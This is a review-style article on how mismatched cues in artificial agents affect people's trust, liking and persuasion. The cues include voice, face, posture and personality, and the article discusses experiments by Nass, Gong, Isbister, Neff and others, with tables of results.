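# Mismatched voice, face and posture in artificial agents: effects on trust and persuasion

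## What it means for an agent's cues to match, and how a mismatch is tested

An artificial agent is a computer-controlled speaker that gives people information, asks them questions or tries to change their minds. Some agents are only a voice. Sproat (2006), in a review of the book *Wired for Speech*, mentions the airline telephone line that reports arrival times and the American weather radio service, which broadcasts forecasts in a synthetic voice (speech that a computer generates from text). An embodied agent also has a visible face or body, often that of an animated figure on a screen. *Conversational Agents* (2022), a survey of the field, counts social robots as embodied agents too.

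People form a view of an artificial agent from its voice, face, gaze, gestures, posture and wording. These social cues suggest what a speaker is like or feels, and they match to the degree that they point to the same kind of speaker, the same emotion or the same personality. An artificial agent's cues often don't match. Since the 1990s researchers have tested whether people trust an agent less when this happens and, as a separate question, whether its messages persuade them less.

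### Why the cues come apart

A person's face and voice come as a pair, but designers choose an agent's separately, as Gong and Nass (2007) observe in *When a Talking-Face Computer Agent is Half-Human and Half-Humanoid*. The parts also come from different systems, which do not improve at the same pace. *Human or Robot?* (Ferstl, Thomas and colleagues, 2021) reported that listeners could still easily recognise most commercial synthetic speech, and that automatically generated gestures remained noticeably worse than those recorded from a real performer with motion capture.

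An agent's face and voice often mismatch because each is chosen separately to suit the task. Gong and Nass describe a program from the late 1990s that taught deaf children to speak. It needed an animated head that could turn and be shown without skin to reveal the palate and teeth. It used recorded human speech because the list of syllables and phrases to teach was short enough to record. A translation program of the same period combined the image of a human face with a synthetic voice, since nobody could record users' sentences in advance. Both programs therefore had a half-human speaker.

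Mismatches come in four kinds. A realism mismatch pairs a human or humanlike cue with a plainly artificial one, as the translation program did. In an emotion mismatch, the cues express different feelings, such as a smile with angry words. In a personality mismatch, the cues suggest different personalities, as when a figure with a shy, closed posture talks boldly. In a social identity mismatch, the cues suggest that the speaker belongs to different groups, as when a woman's face speaks with a man's voice or an accent does not fit the face. In a video for PBS's *What Lies Ahead?*, Clifford Nass, the Stanford communication researcher behind much of this work, said that people automatically distrust a computer whose on-screen face and voice appear mismatched. The experimental evidence that this distrust is automatic is stronger for some mismatches than for others.

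A mismatch in realism, such as a human face with a machine's voice, differs from the other kinds because nobody had met one before engineers built it. Everyone has had practice reading people who smile while saying something cruel. Research on people therefore bears directly on mismatches of emotion and personality, but only by analogy on mismatches of realism.

### Inconsistent people

The idea that people fit a speaker's cues together is older than talking computers. In *Forming Impressions of Personality*, Asch (1946) read lists of traits to more than 1,000 students across several experiments and asked them to describe the person who had them. All of them described one coherent character rather than repeating the list. Asch thought that people see each trait in relation to the others, rather than adding up separate traits. To test this, he compared two groups. A group of 90 students heard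 about someone intelligent, skillful, industrious, warm, determined, practical and cautious. Another 76 heard the same list with "cold" in place of "warm". If traits merely added up, the two impressions should have differed only in warmth. But they also differed in how generous, humorous and happy the students thought the person was, though hardly at all in honesty or reliability. The similar ratings for honesty and reliability were evidence against a simple halo effect, in which one good quality improves people's judgment of all the others.

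Later attempts to replicate Asch's experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Forming impressions of personality*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, includes a study by Nauts and colleagues (2014) that found no evidence that warmth takes priority over other traits. A more important limit here is that Asch picked traits that seemed to go together. His experiments show that people build one character out of many cues, but not what happens when the cues clash.

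In a 1971 experiment by Argyle, Alkema and Gilmour, summarised by Gong and Nass, a person's words expressed one attitude, friendly or hostile, while the face, tone of voice and posture expressed the opposite. People rated this inconsistent speaker as less stable, less sincere and more confusing. A year later, Hendrick found that college students liked a hypothetical person less when the description contained inconsistent traits. Hendrick assumed that inconsistency is unpleasant when it seems to belong to someone's character.

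Sincerity is closely related to trust, and research on lying suggests why mismatched cues might reduce both. People control their words better than their faces, and their faces better than their bodies, so a liar's posture can reveal what the words conceal. A listener who notices a mismatch therefore has some reason for suspicion. This reasoning fits mismatched emotions but is much harder to apply to a synthetic voice, which reveals no hidden feeling. A loss of trust in that case would need another explanation, possibly the extra mental effort of judging a speaker whose cues don't match.

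A long series of experiments by Nass and others suggests that people apply mostly the same social rules to computers as to one another, even when they know they are dealing with a machine. This finding is called Computers Are Social Actors. Sproat describes one experiment in which visitors to an online auction site heard a synthetic male or female voice read descriptions of stereotypically male and female goods. They found the descriptions more credible when the gender of the voice matched that of the goods. People's prejudices about accents also carried over to machines.

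Gong and Nass point out that most experiments in this tradition compared one computer with another, so they could not show whether people put artificial faces and voices in the same category as human ones. If people did, a human face with a synthetic voice would not be a mismatch.

### Match the cues, or make each as good as possible?

An agent that must speak sentences nobody has recorded needs a synthetic voice, but its face can be either lifelike and human or plainly animated. Under the maximisation hypothesis, each cue should be as good as possible whatever the quality of the others, so the agent should have the human face. Under the consistency hypothesis, the cues should match in realism even if one of them must become less realistic. The animated face is then the better choice, though it may be the worse face on its own.

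In a 1999 conference paper, *Maximized Modality or Constrained Consistency?*, Nass and Gong compared maximizing each of an agent's cues with matching the cues' realism. Matching improved users' impressions more, according to *Navigating the Combinatorics of Virtual Agent Design Space to Maximize Persuasion* (Parmar, Ólafsson and colleagues, 2020).

Engineers nevertheless usually chose maximisation, which Gong and Nass call "modular excellence". There is a good argument for this, because a clear human voice is easier to follow than a poor synthetic one, and a listener struggling to make out the words may care little whether the face fits. Ferstl and colleagues also favoured the most realistic voice and movement available, even where this produced a mismatch, but not the most realistic appearance.

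The hypotheses give different advice only when at least one cue has to be artificial. The better advice then depends on whether a match matters more to the listener than the quality the designer gives up to get it.

### Why the test needs four versions

Comparing two versions of an agent cannot show that mismatched cues caused people to respond differently. In 1996 Kiesler, Sproull and Waters found that a human face speaking with a synthetic voice drew more negative social judgements than the synthetic voice alone. Gong and Nass think the mismatch is the most likely explanation. But the comparison cannot rule out that people disliked that particular face, or that they dislike having any face on the screen while they work.

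The remedy is a crossed design, in which researchers combine two faces with two voices and collect ratings of each of the four versions. In many experiments, each participant sees only one version. In others, including those of Ferstl and colleagues, each participant sees all of them, which may make a mismatch easier to notice.

The table gives invented trust ratings on a ten-point scale for three imaginary experiments.

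| Imaginary result | Human face, human voice | Human face, synthetic voice | Synthetic face, human voice | Synthetic face, synthetic voice | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect of matching | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Weak effect of matching | 7 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Strong effect of matching | 9 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

With no effect of matching, people dislike the synthetic voice, and it costs the agent two points whichever face it has. Statisticians call this a main effect of voice. It has nothing to do with mismatch. A mismatch effect is an interaction, a result in which the effect of the voice depends on the face. The calculation subtracts one voice difference from the other:

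(human face with human voice − human face with synthetic voice) − (synthetic face with human voice − synthetic face with synthetic voice)

This gives (6 − 4) − (4 − 2) = 0 for the imaginary experiment without a matching effect and (9 − 4) − (4 − 5) = 6 for the one with a strong effect. The terms can be rearranged as the total for the two matched versions minus the total for the two mismatched ones.

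In a simple model, a general preference for human voices cannot by itself produce an interaction, however strong it is. Suppose every rating starts from a baseline *b*, a human face adds *f*, a human voice adds *v*, and a match of either kind adds *m*. The four ratings, in the order of the table, are then *b + f + v + m*, *b + f*, *b + v* and *b + m*. The interaction is (*v + m*) − (*v − m*), or 2*m*, which does not depend on *f* or *v*.

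The same model shows that an interaction is not enough to justify the consistency hypothesis as design advice. The company with the synthetic voice should choose the animated face only if *b + m* is greater than *b + f*, which means *m* must exceed *f*. In the table, *f* is always 2. Where matching has a weak effect, *m* is 1, so with the synthetic voice the animated face scores 3 and the human face scores 4. The company does better with the mismatch even though the interaction is real. The advice changes only where *m* rises to 3, because the matched pair then scores 5 and the mixed pair scores 4.

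In a small experiment by Gong and Nass, *Does Adding a Synthetic Face Always Enhance Speech Interfaces?*, 48 participants heard either synthetic or recorded human speech, with or without a synthetic face. Adding the face made the synthetic speech more socially appealing and the recorded speech less so. The advice on whether to add a face therefore reverses with the voice, and a general liking or disliking of the face cannot explain this interaction. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because each version had only about a dozen participants. The experiment also measured social appeal rather than trust or persuasion.

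### Trust, credibility, liking and persuasion

Researchers have used the crossed design to study several outcomes, and a mismatch may affect one but not another. Trust is willingness to rely on an agent or confide in it. Some experimenters ask people to rate the agent on pairs of adjectives such as "trustworthy" and "untrustworthy". Others measure behaviour, such as how much people disclose about themselves when the agent asks personal questions. Credibility is how believable people judge the agent or its information to be. Liking is how pleasant they find the agent, or its face or voice on its own, and people can like an agent without believing what it says.

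Persuasion is a measured change in attitude, intention or behaviour after the agent's message. Measuring it requires a comparison, usually between people's answers before and after the conversation or between people who met different versions of the agent. A rating of how convincing the agent seemed is not enough, because people may call a speaker convincing without changing what they think, intend or do.

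A study by Parmar and colleagues best illustrates the gap between trust and persuasion. In it, an animated health counsellor encouraged people to appoint someone to make medical decisions for them if they became unable to. The researchers measured persuasion as the change in people's intention to do so, and measured trust and credibility by questionnaire. Trust and credibility were closely correlated, at 0.67 on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Persuasion had almost no correlation with either trust (0.007) or credibility (−0.005). Part of the reason may be that intentions already averaged 7.35 out of 10 before the counsellor made its case, which left many people little room to increase.

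Stern, Mullennix and colleagues (1999) found a similar split between preference and persuasion with voice alone in *The Persuasiveness of Synthetic Speech versus Human Speech*. Listeners preferred the human voice and thought better of its speaker, but there was no evidence that the type of voice affected how much the message persuaded them. Their preference was a main effect of voice, since there was no face for the voice to match.

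## Posture or voice that contradicts the words: stick figures and talking websites

Most experiments on mismatched personality use extraversion, the trait that separates talkative, assertive people from quiet, reserved ones. It shows in both speech and gesture, as Neff, Wang and colleagues explain in *Evaluating the Effect of Gesture and Language on Personality Perception*. Extraverts talk more, faster and louder than introverts, and pause less. They also gesture more often and more widely, with their elbows and hands away from the body, while introverts touch their own bodies more. An agent can therefore combine an extravert's speech with an introvert's posture.

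For *Consistency of Personality in Interactive Characters*, Isbister and Nass (2000) built a stick figure that communicated through text on a screen. The extraverted text made friendly, confident assertions, while the introverted text made tentative suggestions phrased as questions. The figure's posture varied independently of the text. An extraverted figure spread its limbs wide, and an introverted one held them close to its body. This gave two consistent characters and two inconsistent ones, one with extraverted text and an introverted posture and the other with the reverse.

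The 40 participants included both introverts and extraverts. They worked with the figure on the Desert Survival Problem, a standard exercise in which people imagine they have crashed in a desert and rank salvaged items by their value for survival. The figure gave its own views on the items, and participants could then revise their rankings. The exercise suits research on influence because few people know the right order, and researchers can measure how far a revised ranking moves towards the adviser's, whatever the participant thinks of the adviser.

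Participants recognised the figure's personality from its text and from its posture. Both introverted and extraverted participants preferred the consistent characters. Later papers also cite the experiment as showing that inconsistent characters persuade people less.

The claim about persuasion is less certain than the one about liking. The forty participants were split evenly over four characters, and in a group of ten, a couple of stubborn people could shift the average. Participants might also have moved a bottle of water up an imaginary list out of politeness, since the ranking had no real consequences. A later experiment with voices supports the preference for consistent characters, but the later personality experiments described below did not retest influence on decisions.

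A mismatch of this kind could plausibly make advice less convincing because a firm recommendation from a hunched figure can look like a bluff. Timid text with an open posture doesn't look like a bluff, so if this explanation is right, that mismatch should do less harm.

### Consistency, similarity and complementarity

Isbister and Nass tested three ideas, and only the first, cue consistency, concerns mismatched cues. A character is consistent when its text and posture express the same personality. Under similarity, an extraverted user may prefer an extraverted character, as people often prefer others who resemble them. Under complementarity, the same user prefers an introverted character. A designer can make an agent consistent for every user at once, but must know something about each user to apply similarity or complementarity.

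The ideas are easy to confuse because an inconsistent character always resembles the user in one cue and differs in the other. The table shows this for an extraverted user.

| Text | Posture | Consistent? | Cues that resemble an extraverted user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraverted | Extraverted | Yes | 2 |
| Introverted | Introverted | Yes | 0 |
| Extraverted | Introverted | No | 1 |
| Introverted | Extraverted | No | 1 |

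If users simply liked a character more for each cue that resembled them, consistent characters would be no more popular on average than inconsistent ones. One consistent character would match the user in both text and posture and the other in neither, while each inconsistent character would match in one. The averages would also be equal if users preferred opposites, or if text counted for more than posture. But this depends on including both consistent characters. An experimenter who recruited only extraverts, and compared only the consistently extraverted figure with the mixed ones, could easily mistake an effect of similarity for an effect of consistency.

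Isbister and Nass found that people tended to prefer the character whose personality complemented their own. Five years earlier, *Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?* (Nass, Moon and colleagues, 1995) had reported the opposite. That study paired 48 dominant or submissive people with computers whose text was dominant or submissive, and people preferred the computer whose personality resembled their own.

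Both results may be right, since dominance and extraversion are different traits and the earlier computer had no body. They may also reflect chance, because dividing 40 people by their own personality as well as by character leaves about five for each combination. This is less of a problem for the finding about consistency, which pools introverts and extraverts.

### The same test with voice alone

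Nass and Lee (2001) studied voice rather than posture in *Does Computer-Synthesized Speech Manifest Personality?*, using speech that was obviously artificial. They changed four settings of the speech synthesiser to make the extraverted voice faster, louder and higher than the introverted one, with a wider pitch range.

Nass and Lee first tried the voices on a bookselling website, where introverted and extraverted participants each heard one of the two voices read book reviews. Participants recognised the voice's personality. When it matched their own, they liked the voice, the reviews and the reviewer more, although the voice had nothing to do with what the reviewer wrote. The reviews were not deliberately given a personality, so the experiment varied only how well the voice matched the user.

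In a further experiment, set on an auction website, Nass and Lee wrote descriptions of the goods in two styles, one enthusiastic and emphatic, the other restrained, and paired each style with both an extraverted and an introverted voice. People again preferred a voice like their own. They also responded better when emphatic descriptions were read in the extraverted voice and restrained ones in the introverted voice. A matching voice improved trust as well as ratings of the content. Nass and Lee advised designers who want liking and trust to set the speed and pitch range of a voice to suit both the user and the material.

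A general dislike of the fast, loud voice could not explain the benefit of a match, which is an interaction effect. Why listeners responded better to a match is less certain. They may have noticed two personalities in one mismatched speaker, as Nass and Lee supposed, or they may just have heard bad reading, since a flat, quiet delivery doesn't suit an excited sentence. The second explanation doesn't involve personality, but it leads to the same design advice.

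The ratings of trust and content are not evidence of persuasion, and these early experiments have other weaknesses. The samples were small groups of students, who may be more used to computers than other people. The personalities were exaggerated so that participants would notice them, which probably made a mismatch more obvious than it would be in a commercial product. Nass and Lee changed speed, loudness, pitch and pitch range together, so their results can't show which of the four mattered. Extraversion is also only one trait, and it is unusually easy to see and hear. A mismatch in conscientiousness, for instance, might go unnoticed.

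### What people make of mixed cues

Neff and colleagues also studied combinations of words and body language, using an animated woman who recommended restaurants in a synthetic voice. In an introverted recommendation, she said that a restaurant "isn't as bad as the others". In the extraverted ones, which were longer, she praised the food and the friendly service. The animators could also roughly double the number of gestures and change how she performed them. In the most extraverted style, she leaned forward, raised her shoulders and made larger, quicker gestures further from her body.

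Forty people watched all 32 combinations and rated how extraverted and how natural each seemed. All three factors had small effects on perceived extraversion. Wording had the largest standardised weight (0.21), followed by the number of gestures (0.12) and the style of movement (0.09). Neff and colleagues report that the three factors explain 27% of the variation in ratings, but in a fully crossed design that share should equal the sum of the squared weights, which is about 7%.

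The weight for wording is also hard to interpret, because the extraverted recommendations were longer and left room for more gestures. They came with two or three gestures even at the low rate, while the introverted recommendations had only two at the high rate.

The experiment varied consistency within the agent but measured neither trust nor persuasion. It does suggest how people might combine cues that disagree. The results fit the idea that people simply add the cues together, so a woman with extraverted words and introverted gestures comes across as moderately extraverted. If people read the stick figure in the same way, the inconsistent versions may have seemed bland rather than contradictory. People who like a definite personality would then prefer the consistent figures without noticing a clash. Isbister and Nass's experiment can't rule this out, because their consistent characters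 were also the two most extreme.

Researchers could test this by adding a consistent character with a mild personality. If people liked it no better than the mixed characters, the problem would be blandness. If they liked it much better, the problem would be the contradiction.

Thomas, Ferstl and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating How Speech And Animation Realism Influence The Perceived Personality*, varied how realistic an agent's cues were, rather than the personality those cues conveyed. They used recordings of six people in unscripted conversation to create an animated double of each person. The double spoke with either the person's own voice or a synthetic one reading a transcript. It moved either as the person had moved or in a robotic style, which kept the main arm and hand movements but replaced those of the head, torso and legs with stock animation. Viewers rated the double's personality.

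Thomas and colleagues found that movement mattered most for extraversion, and speech for agreeableness and emotional stability. Less realistic movement may have made a character seem more conscientious. Neff and colleagues found that language mattered most for extraversion. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Neff's team varied the words and kept the same synthetic voice, while Thomas's team varied the voice and kept the words.

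Thomas and colleagues' findings suggest that a mismatch in realism can accidentally create a mismatch in personality. A company that keeps an actor's lively voice but replaces the actor's movements with stock animation also makes the character look less extraverted. Viewers may then react to the change in personality as well as to the artificial movement. The researchers did not test whether this lowers trust.

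Posture may matter less when an agent has a face. Cowell and Stanney (2005) listed nonverbal behaviours that ought to make a character seem trustworthy. Facial expression, eye contact and tone of voice increased trust, but adding the recommended posture and gestures did not increase it further. The study did not test mismatch, since all the behaviours were meant to convey trustworthiness, but it raises doubt about how far the stick figure's results apply to more detailed characters. A stick figure offers little to look at except its posture, and Neff and colleagues covered their character's head with a grey square to make viewers attend to the body, so viewers in both experiments had no face to distract them from posture or gesture.

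Many designers nevertheless assume that an agent's cues should be consistent. Sonlu, Güdükbay and Durupinar, for example, call consistent personalities crucial to realistic and engaging agents, and adjust an agent's voice, body movement and facial expression together. In one of their examples, a traveller answers a passport officer's questions as either an extravert or an introvert. This is a sensible way to build a character, but comparing a consistent extravert with a consistent introvert doesn't measure the harm a mismatch does.

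### Does the agent have to resemble its user?

Much of the later research is about how well the agent fits the user. In these studies the agent's own cues may all agree with each other, so a poor fit with the user should not count as evidence against mismatched cues.

The early finding that people prefer a voice like their own has not held up consistently. In a 2019 study of speech assistants for cars, Braun and colleagues found that drivers liked and trusted an assistant more when its personality matched theirs. But when Maxim and colleagues varied how extraverted a virtual human sounded in a conversation about mental health in 2023, matching the user's extraversion didn't make people like the virtual human more or make the intervention more effective. In a thesis on the personality of conversational agents, Voelkel found that users' personalities had minimal effects on the personality they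 wanted in an agent.

Two experiments at the Georgia Institute of Technology cloned the voices of real people, which avoided the objection that the voices in older experiments, made by adjusting a few settings, were caricatures. For the first, Hackney, Zangari and colleagues (2026) gave volunteers a short personality test and chose the most and least extraverted man and woman from 11 usable recordings (*Exploring the Interplay Between Voice, Personality, and Gender in Human-Agent Interactions*). A commercial voice generator cloned these four voices, and each clone read the same passage about burnout at work for nearly five minutes. Each of the 388 students in the experiment heard two voices of the same gender.

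The students could tell the extraverted woman's voice from the introverted woman's, but could not do the same with the men, even though the two men had scored the maximum and the minimum on the test. Hackney and colleagues suggest that the introverted man's Southern accent may have interfered. Each condition had only one speaker, so the effect of his accent can't be separated from that of his personality.

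This also matters for mismatches, because a voice can contradict a text only if people hear a personality in the voice. The introverted man's voice might not have clashed with a boisterous sales pitch. Nass and Lee could expect a clash because they had designed the voices they used to sound different. When a product uses a cloned voice, the speaker's personality may well mismatch the text without listeners noticing.

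Hackney and colleagues also looked at whether students heard their own personality in the voice. Students showed a weak tendency to do this with the first voice (a correlation of 0.124), but it was not significant after correction for the number of tests. Among male students, the correlation was 0.150 and remained significant. The tendency disappeared with the second voice, which students seemed to judge by comparison with the first. Even if students heard themselves in a voice, that would not show that they liked the agent more because of the resemblance.

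*Exploring the Effects of Personality in Human-Agent Interactions* (Hackney, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) used the same four voices to test liking directly. Among 146 students, there was no significant relation between how extraverted they were and how much they liked the first voice they heard. The voice itself mattered more. On a five-point scale, students rated the extraverted woman's voice 3.35 for likeability and the introverted woman's 2.79. The two men's voices scored 3.11 and 2.99, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

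One result did resemble the complementarity that Isbister and Nass had found. Among students who heard an introverted voice first, the more extraverted ones tended to like it more, with a correlation of 0.283. But 30 of these 68 students had heard the introverted man, whose voice earlier listeners could not distinguish from the extraverted man's. Those 30 probably didn't hear an introverted personality, so it is hard to see how they could have been attracted to it as their opposite. Hackney and colleagues had not planned this comparison and treat the result as exploratory.

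They suggest that a voice's fit with its topic may matter more than its fit with the listener. That would be closer to Nass and Lee's auction-site finding that a voice did better if it suited the words. But all the students heard the same passage on burnout, so the experiment could not test this idea. It also did not measure trust or persuasion directly. Its questionnaire covered likeability, perceived intelligence, perceived safety, and how human and lifelike the voice seemed.

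The experiments with cloned voices therefore weaken the case for matching an agent to its user, but they don't change the case Nass and Lee made in 2001 for matching its voice to its words. Updating that case would require giving the cloned voices texts that express different personalities, checking that listeners can hear the difference, and measuring what people do after listening as well as how they rate the speaker.

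## A human face with a synthetic voice, and the reverse

The stick figure and the talking websites were entirely artificial, so only their personalities could clash. The main evidence on speakers that pair a human face with a synthetic voice, or the reverse, comes from two experiments that Gong and Nass published in 2007, each with 80 students. In the first, students trusted mismatched interviewers less and took longer to judge them. In the second, students had to follow long spoken book reviews, and a clear voice mattered more to their opinion of the reviews and the books than a voice that matched the face.

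### The talking faces of the 1990s

Other researchers had already built half-human speakers to study whether people respond socially to a face on a computer. *Social Presence in Web Surveys* (Tourangeau, Couper and Steiger, 2001) describes two of these experiments. In the earlier one, from 1994, Walker, Sproull and Subramani gave people a questionnaire either as text or through one of two talking faces. People who answered a face spent more time, made fewer mistakes and wrote more comments than those who got the text. They liked the more expressive face less.

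In 1996 Sproull, Kiesler and colleagues used a talking face, either stern or pleasant, for a career counselling interview. Compared with people who read the questions as text, people who answered the face felt less relaxed and less confident, and presented themselves in a better light.

The same year, Kiesler, Sproull and Waters used a talking face in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, although both do better if they cooperate. As mentioned earlier, participants judged a human face with a synthetic voice more harshly than the voice alone.

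According to Gong and Nass, both 1996 experiments paired video of a real person's face with a computer-generated voice, though the researchers hadn't considered that this mismatch might matter. The mismatch makes the career interview hard to interpret. Compared with the text, the talking face added a face, a voice and a mismatch between the two, any of which could have made people uneasy.

The 48-person experiment by Gong and Nass, described earlier, came closer to testing matching, but half the participants saw no face and the other half saw a synthetic one. A recorded voice alone is not a matched pair, as a person speaking on film would be. The experiment could show that a synthetic face suits a synthetic voice better than it suits a human voice, but not how people respond to a human face with either voice.

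### Four interviewers

For their first study of 2007, Gong and Nass recruited 40 men and 40 women from a large communication course at a private university on the American west coast. All were native English speakers and received course credit. The researchers told the students they were testing a prototype interviewing system. Each student met one of four interviewers, with ten men and ten women per interviewer.

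The human face and voice belonged to a white male graduate student in drama, who spoke with a neutral expression and tone. The synthetic face was Baldi, a computer-animated head with the features of a white man. The synthetic voice was a male American one from Festival, a program that turns text into speech. Baldi and Festival came in the same free software toolkit. When asked afterwards, every student correctly said whether the face and the voice were real or computer-made.

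The lips had to fit the speech in all four versions. People combine what they see with what they hear. When a speaker's lips form "ga" and the sound is "ba", for example, listeners tend to hear "da". Bad dubbing might therefore put people off even if both the face and the voice were human.

For the matched versions, the researchers filmed the actor speaking and used the toolkit to animate Baldi speaking in Festival's voice. To give Baldi the human voice, they fed the actor's recording into the toolkit, which moved Baldi's lips to fit. For the human face with the synthetic voice, the actor practised mouthing along to Festival, and the researchers filmed him and dubbed Festival's speech onto the video. They thought that stretching an image of his face over Baldi's head instead would look less lifelike. Speech experts judged the lip movements excellent and about equally good in all four versions.

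The interviewer began with easy questions about age, gender, hometown and hobbies. It then asked nine intimate questions, such as what students felt most guilty about and what really bothered them about a best friend. Gong and Nass took these nine from an earlier study by Moon, leaving out two about sexual fantasy and arousal. The interviewer spoke each question in a single sentence, and the student typed an answer. Students could click a button to hear a question again, but did so only three times in 1,040 opportunities, so trouble understanding the synthetic voice is unlikely to explain the results.

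The researchers counted the words in each answer as a behavioural measure of trust. Two coders, who didn't know which interviewer a student had met, also rated how much each answer revealed and how intimate it was. Afterwards the students rated the interviewer on six pairs of adjectives, including "reliable/unreliable" and "safe/dangerous". The computer recorded how long they spent on each page of the questionnaire.

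### Less trust and slower judgement

Gong and Nass give separate averages for men and women. The table combines them.

| | Human face, human voice | Human face, synthetic voice | Synthetic face, human voice | Synthetic face, synthetic voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 7) | 4.96 | 4.35 | 4.30 | 4.96 |
| Judging time (seconds per item) | 4.2 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 4.2 |
| Words per intimate answer | 17.7 | 11.2 | 9.0 | 11.3 |
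| How well face and voice matched (1 to 10) | 7.35 | 2.66 | 4.09 | 6.95 |

The trust ratings show a very clear interaction between face and voice. The human face had no general advantage over Baldi, and neither did the human voice over Festival. The calculation used earlier for the imaginary experiments gives (4.96 − 4.35) − (4.30 − 4.96) = 1.27, so matching the face and voice raised trust by half of that, or about 0.6 points. With 20 students for each interviewer, the 95% confidence interval for this increase runs from about 0.3 to 1 point.

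The consistency hypothesis is useful as design advice only if results follow this pattern. A company that had to use Festival's voice would have earned more trust by pairing it with Baldi than with the actor's face, and one that had to use Baldi would have done better with Festival than with a real man's voice, even though the real voice was far clearer and more pleasant. The wholly artificial interviewer was crude, but it earned as much trust as the wholly human one.

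Students also took about 0.9 seconds longer over each item when the interviewer was mismatched, an increase of roughly a fifth. They judged the all-synthetic interviewer as quickly as the all-human one, so the delay doesn't seem to come from artificial faces or voices being harder to process in themselves. Gong and Nass interpret it as extra processing effort, but the delay alone doesn't show whether such effort would make people less trusting.

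The time measure is rough. It is the time spent on a questionnaire page divided by the number of items, which includes reading the items and clicking the answers. Some items also asked about the student's own feelings, so a student who hesitated over how to describe an odd experience would count as slow even if they had recognised what the interviewer was without effort.

The students gave the human actor's face with Festival's synthetic voice a lower match rating (2.66) than Baldi with the human voice (4.09). Yet the two pairings lost about the same amount of trust, so distrust did not seem to grow with the size of the mismatch the students noticed.

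Among men, the pattern was even reversed. They gave Baldi with the human voice a middling 4.76 for match but trusted it least, at 4.00. They gave the actor with the synthetic voice only 2.65 for match but 4.55 for trust, not far below the 4.83 they gave him with his own voice. Women's trust fell mainly when the actor had the synthetic voice, from 5.09 to 4.15. With ten people in each of these groups, the differences may be due to chance. Men and women each showed the overall interaction, but the study was too small to show which mismatch does more harm, or to whom.

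### Disclosure doesn't follow the same pattern

Students wrote less on average for the mismatched interviewers, and the interaction is statistically as strong as the one for trust. But most of the interaction comes from their long answers to the all-human interviewer, which averaged 17.7 words, compared with 9.0 to 11.3 for the others.

The same arithmetic gives (17.7 − 11.2) − (9.0 − 11.3) = 8.8, so in the simple model a match added about 4.4 words. A human face added about 4.3 words regardless of the voice, although it had no such separate benefit for trust. If a designer has to use a synthetic voice, matching and maximisation do about equally well, since Baldi drew 11.3 words with that voice and the actor's face drew 11.2. Matching beat maximisation only when the designer had to use the synthetic face, since Baldi drew 2.3 more words with Festival's voice than with the actor's.

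Students said they trusted the all-synthetic interviewer as much as the real man, but told it about a third less. Perhaps they felt they owed a proper answer to a person but not to a machine. Or they may have called the machine "safe" and "reliable" because it can't gossip, without wanting to confide in it. Either way, the ratings and the behaviour don't measure quite the same thing, and the word counts support the consistency hypothesis less strongly than the Gong and Nass summary suggests.

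Coders' ratings of how much the answers revealed followed the same pattern as the word counts. Their ratings of intimacy leaned the same way, but the interaction was not significant. The researchers suggest that the questions were so personal that any real answer was bound to be fairly intimate. Students who wrote more for the human interviewer may simply have been wordier.

The students also reported on the questionnaire how guarded, hesitant and questioning they had felt. Women felt more hesitant with the mismatched interviewers. Men felt most hesitant with the all-synthetic interviewer, which they also trusted most.

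### Women disliked the mismatched interviewers

Both men and women trusted the mismatched interviewers less and took longer to judge them, but only women came to dislike them. The students rated how well various words described the interviewer. Gong and Nass averaged the ratings for words such as "disturbing" and "frustrating" into a negativity score, and those for words such as "strange" and "unusual" into a second score. Both scores run from 1 to 10.

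| | Human face, human voice | Human face, synthetic voice | Synthetic face, human voice | Synthetic face, synthetic voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negativity, women | 2.71 | 6.04 | 5.24 | 4.48 |
| Negativity, men | 3.60 | 4.29 | 3.47 | 3.85 |
| Strangeness, women | 4.33 | 6.07 | 6.30 | 4.75 |
| Strangeness, men | 4.20 | 5.15 | 4.76 | 5.59 |

Men seem to have judged the face and the voice separately. They found the interviewer a little stranger with the synthetic voice, whichever face it had, and they liked the actor's voice equally well with his own face and with Baldi's. Women's ratings of a face or voice depended on what it was paired with. On a seven-point scale, they gave the same recording of the actor's voice 4.44 with his own face and 2.92 with Baldi's. They gave the same Baldi face 3.36 with the synthetic voice and 2.28 with the human one.

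The researchers had predicted a difference like this because, in earlier studies of people, women paid more attention than men to nonverbal cues and read them more accurately. All four interviewers asked the same questions, so the pairing of face and voice was a nonverbal cue.

One of their tests of the prediction is weak. They counted five measures on which only women showed a significant preference for matching and none on which only men did, and treated this as five separate results. But the same 40 women supplied all five, and a woman who finds an interviewer disturbing will probably also call it strange. A better test is whether the effect of matching differed significantly between men and women on each measure. It did on four of the five, all except liking for the voice. The difference in negativity and strangeness also appeared again in the second study, with new students.

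The reason for the difference is less certain than the difference itself. The actor, Baldi and Festival's voice were all male, so only the women were answering intimate questions from a figure of the opposite sex. Women might be more sensitive to mismatches in general, or people might be more sensitive to them in the opposite sex. An experiment that also used a female interviewer could distinguish between these explanations.

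The men trusted the mismatched interviewers less, though they didn't find them stranger or more disturbing. A mismatch can therefore reduce trust even when people don't report unease.

### When the message is long

Gong and Nass recognized that the interview might have exaggerated the importance of matching the voice to the face. People become guarded when a stranger asks what they feel guilty about, and may then notice anything odd about the stranger. The questions were also only one sentence long, so they didn't expose the main weakness of synthetic speech. In an earlier experiment by Lai and colleagues, people understood more than 90% of short phrases in both human and synthetic speech, but found long messages much harder to follow in a synthetic voice.

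The second study used the same four talking faces to present novels on a prototype book website. The participants were another 80 students, half of them women, from the same course in a later term. Each listened to five reviews of 134 to 193 words, the first for practice. The screen showed the book's cover but not the review's text, and students could not replay anything. None had read the books. After each review, they rated from 1 to 10 how well they had understood it, what they thought of it, and how likely they were to enjoy, recommend or buy the book. The table again averages the ratings of men and women.

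| | Human face, human voice | Human face, synthetic voice | Synthetic face, human voice | Synthetic face, synthetic voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 8.0 | 5.4 | 7.6 | 5.1 |
| Evaluation of the review | 6.4 | 4.4 | 6.4 | 3.8 |
| Intention about the book | 4.7 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| Judging time (seconds per item) | 4.4 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 4.1 |

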